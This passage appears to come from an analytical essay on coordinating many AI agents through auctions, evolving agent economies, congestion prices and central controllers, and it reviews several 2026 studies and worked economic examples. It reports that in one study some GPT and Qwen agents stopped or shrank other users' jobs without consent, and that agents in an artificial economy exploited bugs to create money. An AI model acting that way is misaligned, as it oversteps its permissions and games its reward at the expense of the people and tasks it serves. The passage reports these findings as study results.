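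The better market performed almost as well as the larger model at a tenth of the cost. The two ways of learning to bid differed by 33 points, more than the 25-point gap between the better market and the central agent with the same model. On HotpotQA, where an answer needs facts from two documents, the market and the central agent both scored about 85%, but the market cost eight times as much. On olympiad mathematics, the auction scored 74.8% and a central controller working from a prompt scored 72.6%, with both using about the same number of extra reasoning steps.

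The market's bidding networks were trained on these kinds of task, while the central controllers had only prompts, so some of the market's advantage may come from training. Gemp and colleagues didn't include a central router trained on the same results, which would have been a fairer comparison. Their market also relies on a central model, which reads the state of the task and scores each agent's relevance from 0 to 10 before bidding starts. On HotpotQA, this model accounted for about 94% of the market's running cost.

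## Agent economies that select and train their own members

In the auctions for programming tasks, a model that repeatedly overbid stayed in the market and kept taking work from better models. An older line of research lets the market remove such an agent. Each agent has a balance and disappears when it runs out of money, while agents that earn a lot produce altered copies of themselves. Because one owner runs the whole system and the money is only a score, these economies are training methods, and the alternatives to them include central training as well as central control.

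### The Hayek machine

The payment rule, under which whoever acts pays whoever set up the situation, comes from Holland's bucket brigade, which Gemp and colleagues also drew on. In Holland's version, the agents were rules, and several could be active at once and share a reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, pointed out that a rule could then profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action made things worse. The Hayek machine, from Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), prevents this by auctioning the right to act on the whole problem to one agent at a time.

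The agents in the 2000 version were short programs that began as random code. At each step, every agent simulated its program on the current state and estimated the value of the result. It bid this estimate, or its whole balance if that was lower. The highest bidder paid the previous winner, ran its program for real, and collected any reward plus the next winner's bid. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital funded a mutated child and took a share of the child's profits. An agent whose balance fell below its starting capital dropped out.

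The main test was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks, with a reward only for a complete copy. The economy's best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block stacks, while a neural network trained by a standard method solved stacks of no more than eight blocks. Both had a hand-written function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the economy reached about 50 blocks and the network reached four.

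On a sliding-car puzzle, the winning bids in one solution were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. The first three agents each received more than they paid. A fourth agent took the last two turns and lost 0.7 because it slightly overestimated the reward, though it made money on other puzzles. The rising bids show that the agents could detect progress towards a solution.

Small changes to the rules destroyed this cooperation. When Baum and Durdanovic drew the winner at random, with higher bids only more likely to win, the economy never got past six blocks. When bugs let agents create money, the agents learned to exploit the bugs and stopped solving problems. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001), rebuilt a later version and stalled at stacks of about five. When they installed five rules already known to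 solve the problem, the system reached stacks of 20 within 800 attempts. Progress slowed sharply once these agents were allowed to create new ones, probably because each new agent automatically outbid those that already worked.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a later variant that used second-price auctions and came with a proof that an equilibrium of the market gives the best possible overall behaviour. The proof doesn't guarantee that mutation and bankruptcy will find the equilibrium, and Kwee and colleagues had trouble finding it.

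### Prompts in place of programs

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, revived the design with language models. All the agents in a population share one model, whose weights never change. An agent consists of a prompt that decides when it should act, a prompt that tells it what to do, a fixed bid and a balance. A task runs as follows:

1. The model reads the current state with each agent's first prompt and decides whether that agent is eligible.
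2. The eligible agent with the highest bid acts.
3. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent in a task pays the house, which keeps the money.
4. The agent that acts last collects the reward for the result.

Agents pay rent at intervals between tasks, so those that never act gradually run out of money. The system replaces bankrupt agents in two ways. Exploitation makes a small change to the richest agent's prompt. Exploration rewrites the prompt of a failed or poor agent to correct what went wrong.

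The first time a new agent is eligible, it gets a bid slightly higher than any competitor's, so it wins and the system tests it at least once. The bid never changes after that. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, but these fixed bids worked best. MarketBench's finding that models judge their own chances poorly may help explain why model-chosen bids did worse.

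No agent can change its bid, so none can understate or exaggerate it strategically. The results therefore don't show how strategic bidders would behave under this payment rule. Selection still pushes bids toward what a turn is worth. An agent that bids more than that loses money until it goes bankrupt, while one that bids less makes a profit and has children, which bid slightly more and take over its work. Qi and colleagues prove that, if conditions are stable and good new agents keep appearing, the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up between *V* − ε and *V*, where *V* is the value of the best available agent's turn and ε is the largest amount by which a newcomer outbids its competitors.

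### How a reward travels backwards

For example, a research task might pay 10 for a correct answer and take three steps. A searcher is eligible when there are no documents, a reader when there is an unread document, and a writer when there are notes. Each competes only with agents of its own kind. All three start with a bid of 1, and there is no rent.

| Bids (searcher, reader, writer) | Searcher's profit | Reader's profit | Writer's profit |
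| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 1, 1, 8 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| 1, 6, 8 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

At first, the writer keeps nearly the whole reward. It becomes the richest agent, so the system copies it, and each new writer bids a little more than the last. Once the writers' bid reaches 8, the reader makes most of the profit, so the system copies it too. The new readers' rising bids then pass money to the searcher. After many tasks the searcher earns 5 each time, even though nobody specified that the search mattered.

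A new searcher enters with a bid of 1.5 and a balance of 5, and it finds pages about the wrong company. No reader is eligible, so the task ends and the new searcher loses 1.5. Its balance falls from 5 to 3.5, 2, 0.5 and −1, so it goes bankrupt after four tasks, having outbid the good searcher on all of them. This does little harm in training, because Qi and colleagues restore the survivors' balances after a bankruptcy and replay the task. On live work, four jobs in a row would fail.

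A searcher that supplies a bad page also has to bear the loss only if the next agent can recognise that the page is bad. If a reader bidding 6 accepts the page, the searcher makes 4.5 and the reader loses 6. The searcher then keeps profiting until more selective readers replace the careless ones.

### Results and baselines

Qi and colleagues tested the economy on competition mathematics, financial questions about company filings, open-ended science questions, chip design and the cost of moving data between clouds. They deliberately limited the agents. In mathematics, for example, each could write only 64 to 256 tokens per turn, and in finance each had only one of four tools. Below, a "complete agent" is a single agent with full access to the task.

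| Task | Economy: mean | Economy: best | Baselines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | Complete agent 51.9% |
| Finance | 52.5% | 65.0% | Complete agent 45%, debate 50%, self-improving agents 50% |
| Science | 8.5% | 20.0% | Self-improving agents 1.8% mean, 5.0% best |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | – | Complete agent 43.1, specialised non-language method 80.2 |
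| Cloud transfers, cost (lower is better) | $673 | $657 | Evolutionary coding agent $930, repeated team attempts $999 |

The headline result in mathematics is a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, but 57.0% is the best run; the complete agent scored 51.9%, and the mean is eight points below that. For the science task, Qi and colleagues took the best and mean scores over saved versions of the population as it evolved, but they don't define these scores for mathematics or finance. If the definition is the same, the mean includes partly trained populations and understates the final one, while the best score benefits from being picked after the results were known. The 51.9% is the model's officially reported score, so the complete agent had no chance to improve its prompt on the 100 practice problems.

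On the 20-question finance test, the economy's score rose from 45% to 60% after 30 training tasks, while the baselines scored 45% to 50%. Its lead over the best baselines was two questions. The chip design result, an improvement of about 9%, is more reliable because it is an average over 24 components of a neural network and the complete agent used the same model.

Removing parts of the finance system gives some idea of where its gains come from.

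| Version | Mean | Best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No exploitation (copies of rich agents) | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration (rewritten failures) | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the mean by less than one question out of 20. Removing either source of new agents lowered it far more, so most of the benefit seems to come from improving the prompts. A central trainer could also improve them by reading the logs and rewriting the ones that failed. These experiments don't compare using wealth to decide which prompts to keep with a trainer that uses another method for the same specialists.

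They don't test a strong central controller either, such as an orchestrator that directs the same specialists, with prompts tuned on the same practice tasks. Most of the baselines are single agents, and the debating agents talk to each other without anyone assigning the work. Qi and colleagues prove that the auction approaches the performance of an oracle coordinator if each bid approaches the true value of acting in each situation. But a fixed bid can meet this condition only if acting is about equally valuable in every situation where the agent is eligible.

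In the science runs, the economy was partly a way of finding a good prompt for one agent, which raises the question of how much a fleet needs many agents. Descendants of one "executer" agent carried nine of the eleven successful training tasks. Its prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as counting equations against unknowns and substituting the answer back. An early success took ten turns, with repeated visits to a separate verifier. A later one took three, and the verifier did not take part because the executer had already done its checks.

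The opposite happened in finance, where Qi and colleagues added a generalist with all four tools to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent, while some of the specialists grew to between five and eight. The generalist's prompt had filled up with broad cautions, whereas the specialists' prompts dealt with particular mistakes that were easy to make with their own tools.

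*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports populations of only 10 to 17 agents. In August 2026 the researchers were still planning to compare the economy with a stronger model and with a single model given more computation per problem, all on equal computing budgets. That will be a harder test, because an economy makes many model calls just to find out which agents are eligible.

### Training the agents and their bids together

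Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained the models' weights instead of changing only their prompts, using a method they call market-based post-training. Three agents share a task, each with its own weights and permitted actions. In Minecraft, for example, a logger gathers wood, a miner digs, and a smith crafts and smelts. No agent goes bankrupt, and the payments determine what each agent learns.

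A bid here is a share, from 0 to 0.8, of the agent's income from the turn. The highest bidder acts and passes that share back to the agent that acted before it. If *r* is the immediate reward and *b* the winning bid, then

value at step *t* = *r*ₜ + *b*ₜ₊₁ × (value at step *t* + 1),

and the agent that acted keeps a fraction 1 − *b*ₜ of this value as its training signal. In the three-step research task, let the winning bids be 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The writer keeps 2 of the final 10 and passes back 8. The reader keeps 3.2 and passes back 4.8. The searcher keeps 2.88, and the remaining 1.92 disappears. The reward reaches the searcher after a single task, without waiting for generations of higher bidders. It fades with distance, however: even if every bid is 0.8, only about 11% of a reward reaches back ten steps.

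Xu and colleagues train agents to bid by replaying past decisions. They return to a moment when at least two agents wanted to act, have the winner bid lower so that the runner-up acts instead, and play the task to its end. Training then favours whichever bid led to the higher total reward. An agent therefore learns to give up its turn when the team does better without it, and it has no reason to bid below its true valuation, unlike the bidders in Gemp and colleagues' market, which learned from their own profits. This works when one owner controls all the agents, but a company would be unlikely to train its agent to hand paid work to a rival. The method also needs an environment that can be reset, so agents cannot learn directly from irreversible actions.

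Xu and colleagues compared the team with one agent that had the same base model and the same training compute. These are results on new tasks, with standard errors:

| Task | Market-trained team | Single agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minecraft, reward out of 140 | 41.5 ± 5.9 | 20.3 ± 4.1 |
| Robot navigation, reward | 1.23 ± 0.18 | 0.52 ± 0.14 |
| Document research, correct answers | 21.0 ± 4.1% | 9.0 ± 2.1% |

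The team had three sets of weights and the single agent had only one, so some of the gap may come from specialisation alone. To isolate the effect of bidding, Xu and colleagues kept the trained Minecraft agents and changed only the rule for choosing who acts. Bidding scored 41.5, compared with 23.8 for taking turns and 25.4 for the better of two published coordination methods. This comparison favours the auction because the agents had learned to act alongside it, but a team trained with fixed turns from the start reached only about 15.

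Learning to bid and learning to act also reinforced each other. Untrained agents scored 15.4. Training only the bids raised the score to 21.5, and training only the actions raised it to 27.2. Those two gains add up to about 18 points, but training both raised the score by 26 points.

This is stronger evidence than anything in *Economy of Minds* that choosing agents well matters, but it doesn't show whether the agents should do the choosing. Each replay records which of two agents did better from the same starting point. A central router could learn from those records too, but Xu and colleagues didn't train one.

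They did test larger populations by running up to four copies of each trained Minecraft agent. With 12 agents instead of three, the share of worlds in which at least one of three attempts produced a stone pickaxe rose from about 69% to 94%. For a furnace, it rose from 66% to 91%. The copies add no new skills, so the gain presumably comes from sampling more bids and actions, which also takes more computation.

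The larger team also did better when agents were unavailable. With a dropout probability of 0.9, the team of 12 still earned a mean reward of about 33, compared with 19 for the team of three. If agents drop out independently, the chance that at least one smith is available rises from 10% with one copy to 34% with four. A central controller with spare workers would get this benefit too, but the controller could fail, while the auction can continue when any one agent is missing.

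In all these economies, only one agent acts at a time, whereas a fleet usually has many working at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the state of the task into separate goods, so that agents can buy and work on different parts in parallel. However, the prices of these goods may never settle if agents need some parts together. The design assumes an algorithm that finds the right prices, but computing them is often intractable.

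## Trading scarce capacity and the problem of congestion

Agents that work at the same time compete not only for tasks but also for processing time, calls to shared services, space in each other's inboxes and, if they run batteries or heat pumps, electricity. Whatever one agent takes leaves less for the others, and an agent that pays nothing for what it takes has no reason to take this into account.

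### A fee on a search service

Suppose the ten coding agents from the first example share a document-search service that can answer 100 requests an hour. Each agent has five requests worth $4 each to its work, five worth $2 each, and 40 that are unlikely to help and worth 10 cents each. Reading and rejecting a request takes the service a tenth as much work as answering it.

| Arrangement | Requests sent | Requests answered | Value |
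| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free access, service picks at random | 500 | 55 | $37 |
| Free access, scheduler reads everything and picks the best | 500 | 55 | $210 |
| Fee of $1 a request | 100 | 100 | $300 |

With free access, the service spends nearly half the hour turning requests away. Even a perfect scheduler can't recover this time, because it has to read a request before rejecting it. If traffic doubled to 1,000 requests, reading them would take the whole hour and nobody would get an answer. The fee makes the agents sort their own requests before sending them. The $100 they pay is a transfer, so it doesn't reduce welfare.

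A limit of ten requests per agent would also produce $300 here, because all the agents have the same needs. If five of them had all the valuable requests, the limit would produce only $205, while the fee would still produce $300. But the fee has to be about right, because at $3 the agents would send only the 50 most valuable requests and leave half the service's capacity unused.

### When every customer has an agent

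In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas (2026) simulated this kind of congestion in a marketplace where customers look for contractors. Each customer has hidden preferences over six contractor attributes, and a match forms if it is good enough for both sides. In a small market, AI helped because a language model could infer preferences from a customer's free-text description better than a standard form could, which made it practical for the platform to assign contractors centrally. Central assignment needed fewer messages than individual search, so it did better when each message took enough attention.

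Then every customer got an agent that could message contractors directly. Contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. If contractors had answered as many requests as before, the share would have fallen only to about 10%. They answered about a fifth as many, so the extra requests seem to have reduced the number of useful replies as well as the chance of getting one. When Krishnan and Imas added an exchange where agents could use prices to show how strongly they wanted a match, most of the lost welfare returned.

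The direction of this result follows almost directly from the set-up, in which messages were free to send but costly to handle, and nothing limited their number. The size of the collapse depends on the handling cost, but the essay gives neither that cost nor the level of the price. The 88% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for real marketplaces. Krishnan and Imas also compared the price only with unrestricted messaging, so their simulation can't show whether a quota or a good filter would have worked just as well.

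A charge for attention also works only if the useful senders are the ones who pay it. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, simulated populations of 1,000 to 16,000 agents in which one agent had to find ten of the 24 that shared a private interest. They deliberately set the volume of spam so high that agents reading messages in order of arrival never reached a genuine request. When agents instead first read the messages that came with a deposit, the searching agent found about 60% of the right agents at every population size. Senders got their deposit back if the recipient read and answered the message.

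In those runs, though, only genuine requests carried deposits. When spammers paid the same deposit, agents again read messages in order of arrival, and when spammers paid double, agents read no genuine requests. With a simulated filter that sorted messages with 89% accuracy without using money, requests still reached about half of the right agents.

Unread messages do more damage when agents have to pass requests along. Sreedhar and colleagues tested this on the contact network of a real organisation with 1,005 members. When only half the agents gave priority to deposits, direct searches found 42% as many of the right agents as when all of them did, while searches that went from agent to agent found only 5% as many.

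### Why many agents need money

Agents can be charged for a resource only if they have something to pay with. They could swap resources instead, but a swap requires two agents that each need what the other has. Suppose one agent has a processor slot and needs a test machine, another has the test machine and needs search credits, and a third has the credits and needs the slot. A three-way exchange would give each agent what it needs, but no two of them can make a trade that satisfies both. With money, each agent can sell what it has to one of the others and buy what it needs from the other.

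In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Krishnan and Imas tested language models on a trading problem in which each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Barter worked in very small groups, but its success rate fell below 50% with eight to twelve agents. A central planner did only slightly better. Letting agents issue IOUs led to a few more trades, but the IOUs never circulated as money, even though the agents wrote in conversation that this would be sensible. Adding an exchange with money raised the success rate to 100%. Twelve agents can form 66 pairs, each of which might have to negotiate, but with an exchange each agent deals with only one partner.

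This is weak evidence against central planning. Every agent got what it wanted on the exchange, so an allocation that satisfied everyone existed, and a short program could have found it from a list of what each agent had and wanted. The planner's poor result therefore reflects how that planner worked. The exchange was also a central component, and it handled 46 messages in the eight-agent run. Prices stayed fixed in that run, so money helped as a common means of payment and not as a signal of scarcity. Krishnan and Imas add that they assumed a frictionless exchange, whereas a real one might run short of willing buyers or sellers.

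### Four brokers against a central scheduler

For a test of prices as signals of scarcity, the best comparison with a real controller comes from ordinary programs that share computing capacity. Lovén, Morabito and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomic Federated-Market Orchestration for the Edge-Cloud Continuum*, ran eight-stage jobs on 48 workers divided equally among four brokers. Two brokers represented "edge" sites close to users and two represented a distant cloud, with an artificial delay of 50 milliseconds between the two groups. The cost of using a worker rises with congestion:

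cost = base cost / (1 − share of capacity in use).

A half-busy worker costs twice as much as an idle one, and a worker at 90% of capacity costs ten times as much. A broker prices each kind of stage at the cost of the most expensive worker it needs to meet demand. The brokers exchange these prices every ten seconds. A broker sends a stage elsewhere if the price there plus the transfer cost is lower than its own, and it rejects a job that would cost more than its budget.

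Lovén and colleagues compared the market with two central schedulers. They call both "oracles" because each can see every worker, but both are real programs that take time to run. One is a single process that tracks all the workers and places every stage. The other is "sharded", or split into four processes, one of which collects information from the other three and decides for the whole system. The table gives the mean delay in milliseconds at the lowest and highest of three normal loads. It also includes results for a simple rule that favours nearby workers and uses no prices.

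| Job structure and arrivals per second | Market | Four-shard scheduler | Single-process scheduler | Nearby workers, no prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain, 2 | 1,792 | 1,806 | 1,852 | 1,791 |
| Chain, 10 | 1,852 | 1,901 | 1,908 | 1,845 |
| Merging branches, 2 | 1,170 | 1,165 | 1,199 | 1,170 |
| Merging branches, 10 | 1,246 | 1,253 | 1,285 | 1,240 |
| Interlinked, 2 | 948 | 946 | 973 | 950 |
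| Interlinked, 10 | 988 | 1,010 | 1,008 | 995 |

The market beat the single-process scheduler in all 45 paired runs, by 2 to 4% on average. A true oracle couldn't lose, so the gap probably reflects work piling up at the single process rather than poor decisions. The result is a reason for caution about running a whole fleet through one program, but it isn't a fair test of prices, because the market had four processes to share the work.

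Like the market, the four-shard scheduler has four processes, so the main difference between them is how they decide where to place work. Lovén and colleagues' summary puts the two within 1.5% of each other for every combination of job and load, but their detailed figures are slightly better for the market. It was at worst 0.4% slower, and at the highest load it was 2.6% faster on chains and 2.2% faster on interlinked jobs. Brokers that had only each other's prices, up to about ten seconds old, therefore placed work about as well as a scheduler with a view of the whole system. They did so without information about why a resource had become scarce, like the tin users in Hayek's example.

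At normal loads, however, they hardly needed prices either. The rule that favoured nearby workers came within 7 milliseconds of the market in all nine combinations. The methods differed much more under stress. At 15 jobs a second, a scheduler that assigned jobs to workers in strict rotation completed 3% of them, while the market completed 83% and the four-shard scheduler 84%. An overloaded system has to take account of how busy its workers are, but it can do this with or without prices.

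These tests used timed delays in place of real AI work, and all the machines were in one data centre. Lovén and colleagues also assumed that the brokers cooperated under a single operator. Brokers with different owners might inflate their prices or hide spare capacity, so the result applies most directly to a fleet with one owner.

### Congestion prices in a freight market

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested congestion pricing with language models as the buyers. Fifty shipper agents chose among 20 trucking carriers every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first one with room. If all three were full, the load stayed behind. The carriers were not agents, and their prices followed a formula:

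new price = old price × (1 + 0.1 × (demand / capacity − 1)).

A carrier that received requests for twice its capacity would thus charge 10% more the next day, up to a cap.

On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents chose the same carrier, because the models reasoned alike. In one run that Ezaki and colleagues traced in detail, the favourite's price reached the cap within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. But the mean price across the market rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and the shippers' surplus halved. (Some of that loss was a gain for the carriers.)

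Demand spread out mainly because full carriers had to turn loads away, whatever they charged, and those loads went to other carriers. Prices mostly determined how quickly shippers stopped asking the favourite carrier. When Ezaki and colleagues slowed price changes to a fifth of their original speed, the favourite lost its share more slowly but ended up at about the same level, around 15 to 17%.

Showing shippers how much room each carrier had left worked better. The three most popular carriers' share of recent first choices fell from 46% to 29%, and shipper surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Total surplus, which leaves out payments, rose from 0.63 to 0.76 because fewer loads were left behind. The display of remaining room changed during the day, whereas prices changed only overnight, after shippers had crowded onto the same carriers. Only five runs used the display, but all five were less concentrated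 than any of the ten without it. A company with a congested fleet could try showing its agents the length of the queue before building a market.

### Separate agents without prices

Agents that share a resource can also try to coordinate by talking. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In these scenarios, researchers shared an overnight token budget, developers shared a queue for merging code before a release, patients competed for appointments at a full clinic, and groups of people placed a joint order or booking. The users were served either by a team, in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other, or by a coordinator, a single agent that served them all.

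Agents in the teams couldn't bid, pay or trade for the shared resource, so the study compares central control with conversation, not with a market.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token budget, share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue, share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
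| Clinic, urgent patient booked on time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

The clinic figures come from scenarios in which a patient's details arrived over several calls. When one call contained all the details, the gap was much smaller for three of the five models. In the group orders and bookings, one user had a specific request, such as only a side dish, and the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

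Paliskara and colleagues found several causes:

- Many agents in large teams did nothing. Between teams of four and teams of sixteen in the token-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.
- Teams rarely put the most valuable work first. In the merge queue, their order matched the order of value for 19 to 49% of pairs, compared with 97 to 100% for the coordinator.
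- Some agents interfered with others. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so.
- Agents acted before they had read their messages. In group orders and bookings, the special request was sent in time in at least 94% of completed team runs, but the agent that completed the order had it in view in only 47 to 67%.

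A price might help with the order of work, since an agent with a minor job would have a reason to give up tokens or its place in the queue. It wouldn't make an idle agent act, or make an agent read its messages before going ahead. Simple rules worked well for those problems. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45% when they were rerun without the block.

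Other changes let some teams outperform the coordinator. In the token-budget setting, teams with a lead told to rank jobs by value did so in groups of four and eight users. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that the coordinator scored without those instructions. Much of the teams' disadvantage therefore came from missing priorities and procedures rather than from the use of separate agents.

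The scenarios also favour the coordinator in one respect, because users describe their needs truthfully, which competing companies might not do.

### Prices that nobody changes

Prices can't ration anything if they don't change with demand. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 language-model agents in a simulated lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. The agents worked and shopped, and some owned businesses where they could change prices and wages.

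Regmi and colleagues compared runs averaging 0.5 tourist arrivals per hour with runs averaging six. Over two simulated weeks, business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs. About 1.5 times as many businesses made a sale, and each of those took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The businesses kept the extra money, so wages were 20% of revenue in the busy runs, compared with 90% in the quiet ones. Owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of menu items in both quiet and busy runs.

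Agents also spent little of the money they received directly. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who had left about 97% of it unspent 13 simulated days later. People typically spend 20% to 50% of such a windfall.

The agents rarely tried to change prices, with about 18 of roughly 28,000 actions per run setting one. In the search-service example, this would be like keeping a quiet-hour fee after the service had become overloaded. The edge-cloud and freight markets avoided the problem because a formula changed their prices automatically.

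The town's results don't prove that language models can't manage prices. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the starting menu to be sticky, and they can't separate the effect of that design from the agents' own inaction. The main comparison also had only about nine runs at each level of tourism, all with one mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, to see whether the money starts to move, but they didn't run this test.

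## Why results vary from run to run

Two runs of a fleet with the same agents and rules rarely end the same way. Some of the variation comes from the tasks and the models, and would exist under any form of control. A market adds variation because bids may be wrong and trades may happen in a different order. Agents that learn add still more, because each one changes the conditions the others face.

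### Where the spread comes from

Suppose the coding fleet gets 50 bugs a week. It fixes 30 on average in an easy week and 20 in a hard one, and both kinds of week are equally common. Language models also choose their words partly at random. If the company could rerun the same week many times, the number of fixes would vary with a standard deviation of 3. The two variances add up:

total variance = variance between weeks + average variance within a week = 25 + 9 = 34,

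which is a standard deviation of 5.8 bugs. A company that only reruns this week's bugs will see the 3 and miss the larger part.

Noisy bids can widen the spread further. In the example with ten agents and four slots, a perfect allocation was worth $340 an hour. Suppose every bid is $15 too high or $15 too low, with equal chances. The agents with the four best bugs still win, because the fourth-best bug is worth $70 and its agent never bids below $55, while the fifth-best is worth $30 and its agent never bids above $45. A single owner of all ten agents would therefore still get $340 every hour. But the winners pay the fifth-highest bid, which is now nearly always either $25 or $45, so if the agents belonged to ten separate companies, the winners' bills could almost double from one hour to the next.

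When bids are off by $24, the agent with the $30 bug sometimes bids $54 while the agent with the $70 bug bids $46. This happens a quarter of the time and costs $40. The auction then averages $330 an hour with a standard deviation of $17, while the controller gets $280 every hour. The auction's wider spread does no harm here, since even a bad hour brings in $300, which is more than the controller gets.

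When agents trade one pair at a time, the total gain depends on who meets whom. Suppose a slot is worth $50 to one buyer and $30 to another, and giving one up would cost one seller $20 and another $40. The total gain is highest, at $30, when the $50 buyer trades with the $20 seller and the other two don't trade. If the agents pair up at random, half the time the $50 buyer meets the $40 seller and the $30 buyer meets the $20 seller. Both pairs then trade and gain $10 each, for a total of $20. An auctioneer that collects all the bids and asks before matching them achieves the full $30 gain every time.

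Turnover is a poor measure of welfare. The worse outcome has more trades and, if each pair trades at the price midway between the buyer's value and the seller's cost, twice the turnover ($45 + $25 = $70 instead of $35).

Learning can make a fleet's results depend on its history. If one agent discovers that slots are cheap at noon and moves its work to that time, others may learn to do the same and drive up the price, so that what the first agent learned is no longer true.

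### What a few runs can establish

If a fleet has a 50% chance of completing each of 50 tasks, the number it completes has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5. The standard deviation of the difference between two such runs is √2 times as large, or 5 tasks. Two identical fleets will therefore differ by six or more tasks about 27% of the time. MarketBench ran the same market twice and got 29 and 23 passes, a difference of six, so a gap of that size between a market and a router is weak evidence that either is better.

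Five tasks is the right figure if every run draws new tasks. If both runs use the same 50 tasks, it is an upper limit, because some tasks are nearly always easy and others nearly always hard. With 25 tasks at a 90% chance of success and 25 at 10%, the average is still half, but the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of only 3. A gap of six or more would then occur by chance about 7% of the time. Researchers can take advantage of this by giving both arrangements the same tasks and comparing them task by task. (Both calculations assume that agents succeed or fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the spread is wider.)

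Detecting a small advantage takes many runs. Suppose one arrangement completes, on average, three more tasks out of 50 than another. If each run uses new tasks, an experiment would need about 22 runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Spread is even harder to measure than the mean. If two arrangements have normally distributed results with the same true spread, and a researcher runs each three times, one will appear to have at least twice the standard deviation of the other 40% of the time. With 30 runs, the true standard deviation is probably between 20% below the estimate and 34% above it.

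A system's best run overstates its average performance. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or more than five tasks in the 50-task example. An erratic system can therefore have a better best run than a steady system with the same mean, which is one reason to discount the best runs in *Economy of Minds*.

### Prices and quotas

Getting a better average sometimes means accepting a wider spread. Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the Pandora problem, worked out when this is worthwhile in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A planner wants some amount of a good but doesn't yet know what it will cost to produce. The planner can fix the amount, or announce a price and let the producers decide how much to make.

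Suppose a company wants its agents to run about ten hours of software tests a day. At ten hours, a little more testing costs $20 an hour and is worth $20 an hour. The hourly cost rises by $2 with each further hour, and the hourly value falls by $1. On easy days, testing costs $2 an hour less than expected, and on hard days it costs $2 an hour more.

Under a quota, the agents test for 10 hours every day. Under a price of $20, they continue until another hour would cost more than $20, so they test for 11 hours on easy days and 9 on hard days. On an easy day, the 11th hour costs $19 and is worth $19.50, a gain of 50 cents over the quota. On a hard day, skipping the 10th hour saves $21 and loses $20.50 of value, also a gain of 50 cents.

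If the value of testing now falls by $4 with each further hour, the eleventh hour is worth only $18 but still costs $19. The hour that the agents skip on a hard day would have been worth $22, and skipping it saves $21. The price therefore does $1 worse than the quota on both kinds of day.

Weitzman's formula covers both cases:

advantage of prices = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the shift in marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), C″ is how fast marginal cost rises with quantity, and B″ is how fast marginal benefit changes with quantity, which is negative when it falls. If marginal cost shifts by θ, the producers change their output by −θ/C″. With a constant marginal benefit, this change would gain θ²/(2C″) over the quota. A falling marginal benefit reduces this gain by adding the negative term B″θ²/(2C″²). Adding the two terms and averaging over θ gives the formula.

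| | B″ = −1 | B″ = −4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage of prices (σ² = 4, C″ = 2) | +0.5 | −1 |
| Variance of quantity under a price | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of quantity under a quota | 0 | 0 |

Prices are better than quotas when marginal cost changes faster with quantity than marginal benefit does. An owner might set a price for routine document searches, where a few more or fewer make little difference, and a quota for backups, where falling short could be very expensive.

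The amount of testing varies more under the price than under the quota, but welfare varies by the same amount. With the quota, an easy day is $20 better than planned and a hard day $20 worse, because the cost of each of the ten hours shifts by $2. With the price and B″ = −1, the easy day is $20.50 better and the hard day $19.50 worse, so the gap between the days is still $40. The price is therefore riskier only if the company worries about hours of testing rather than money.

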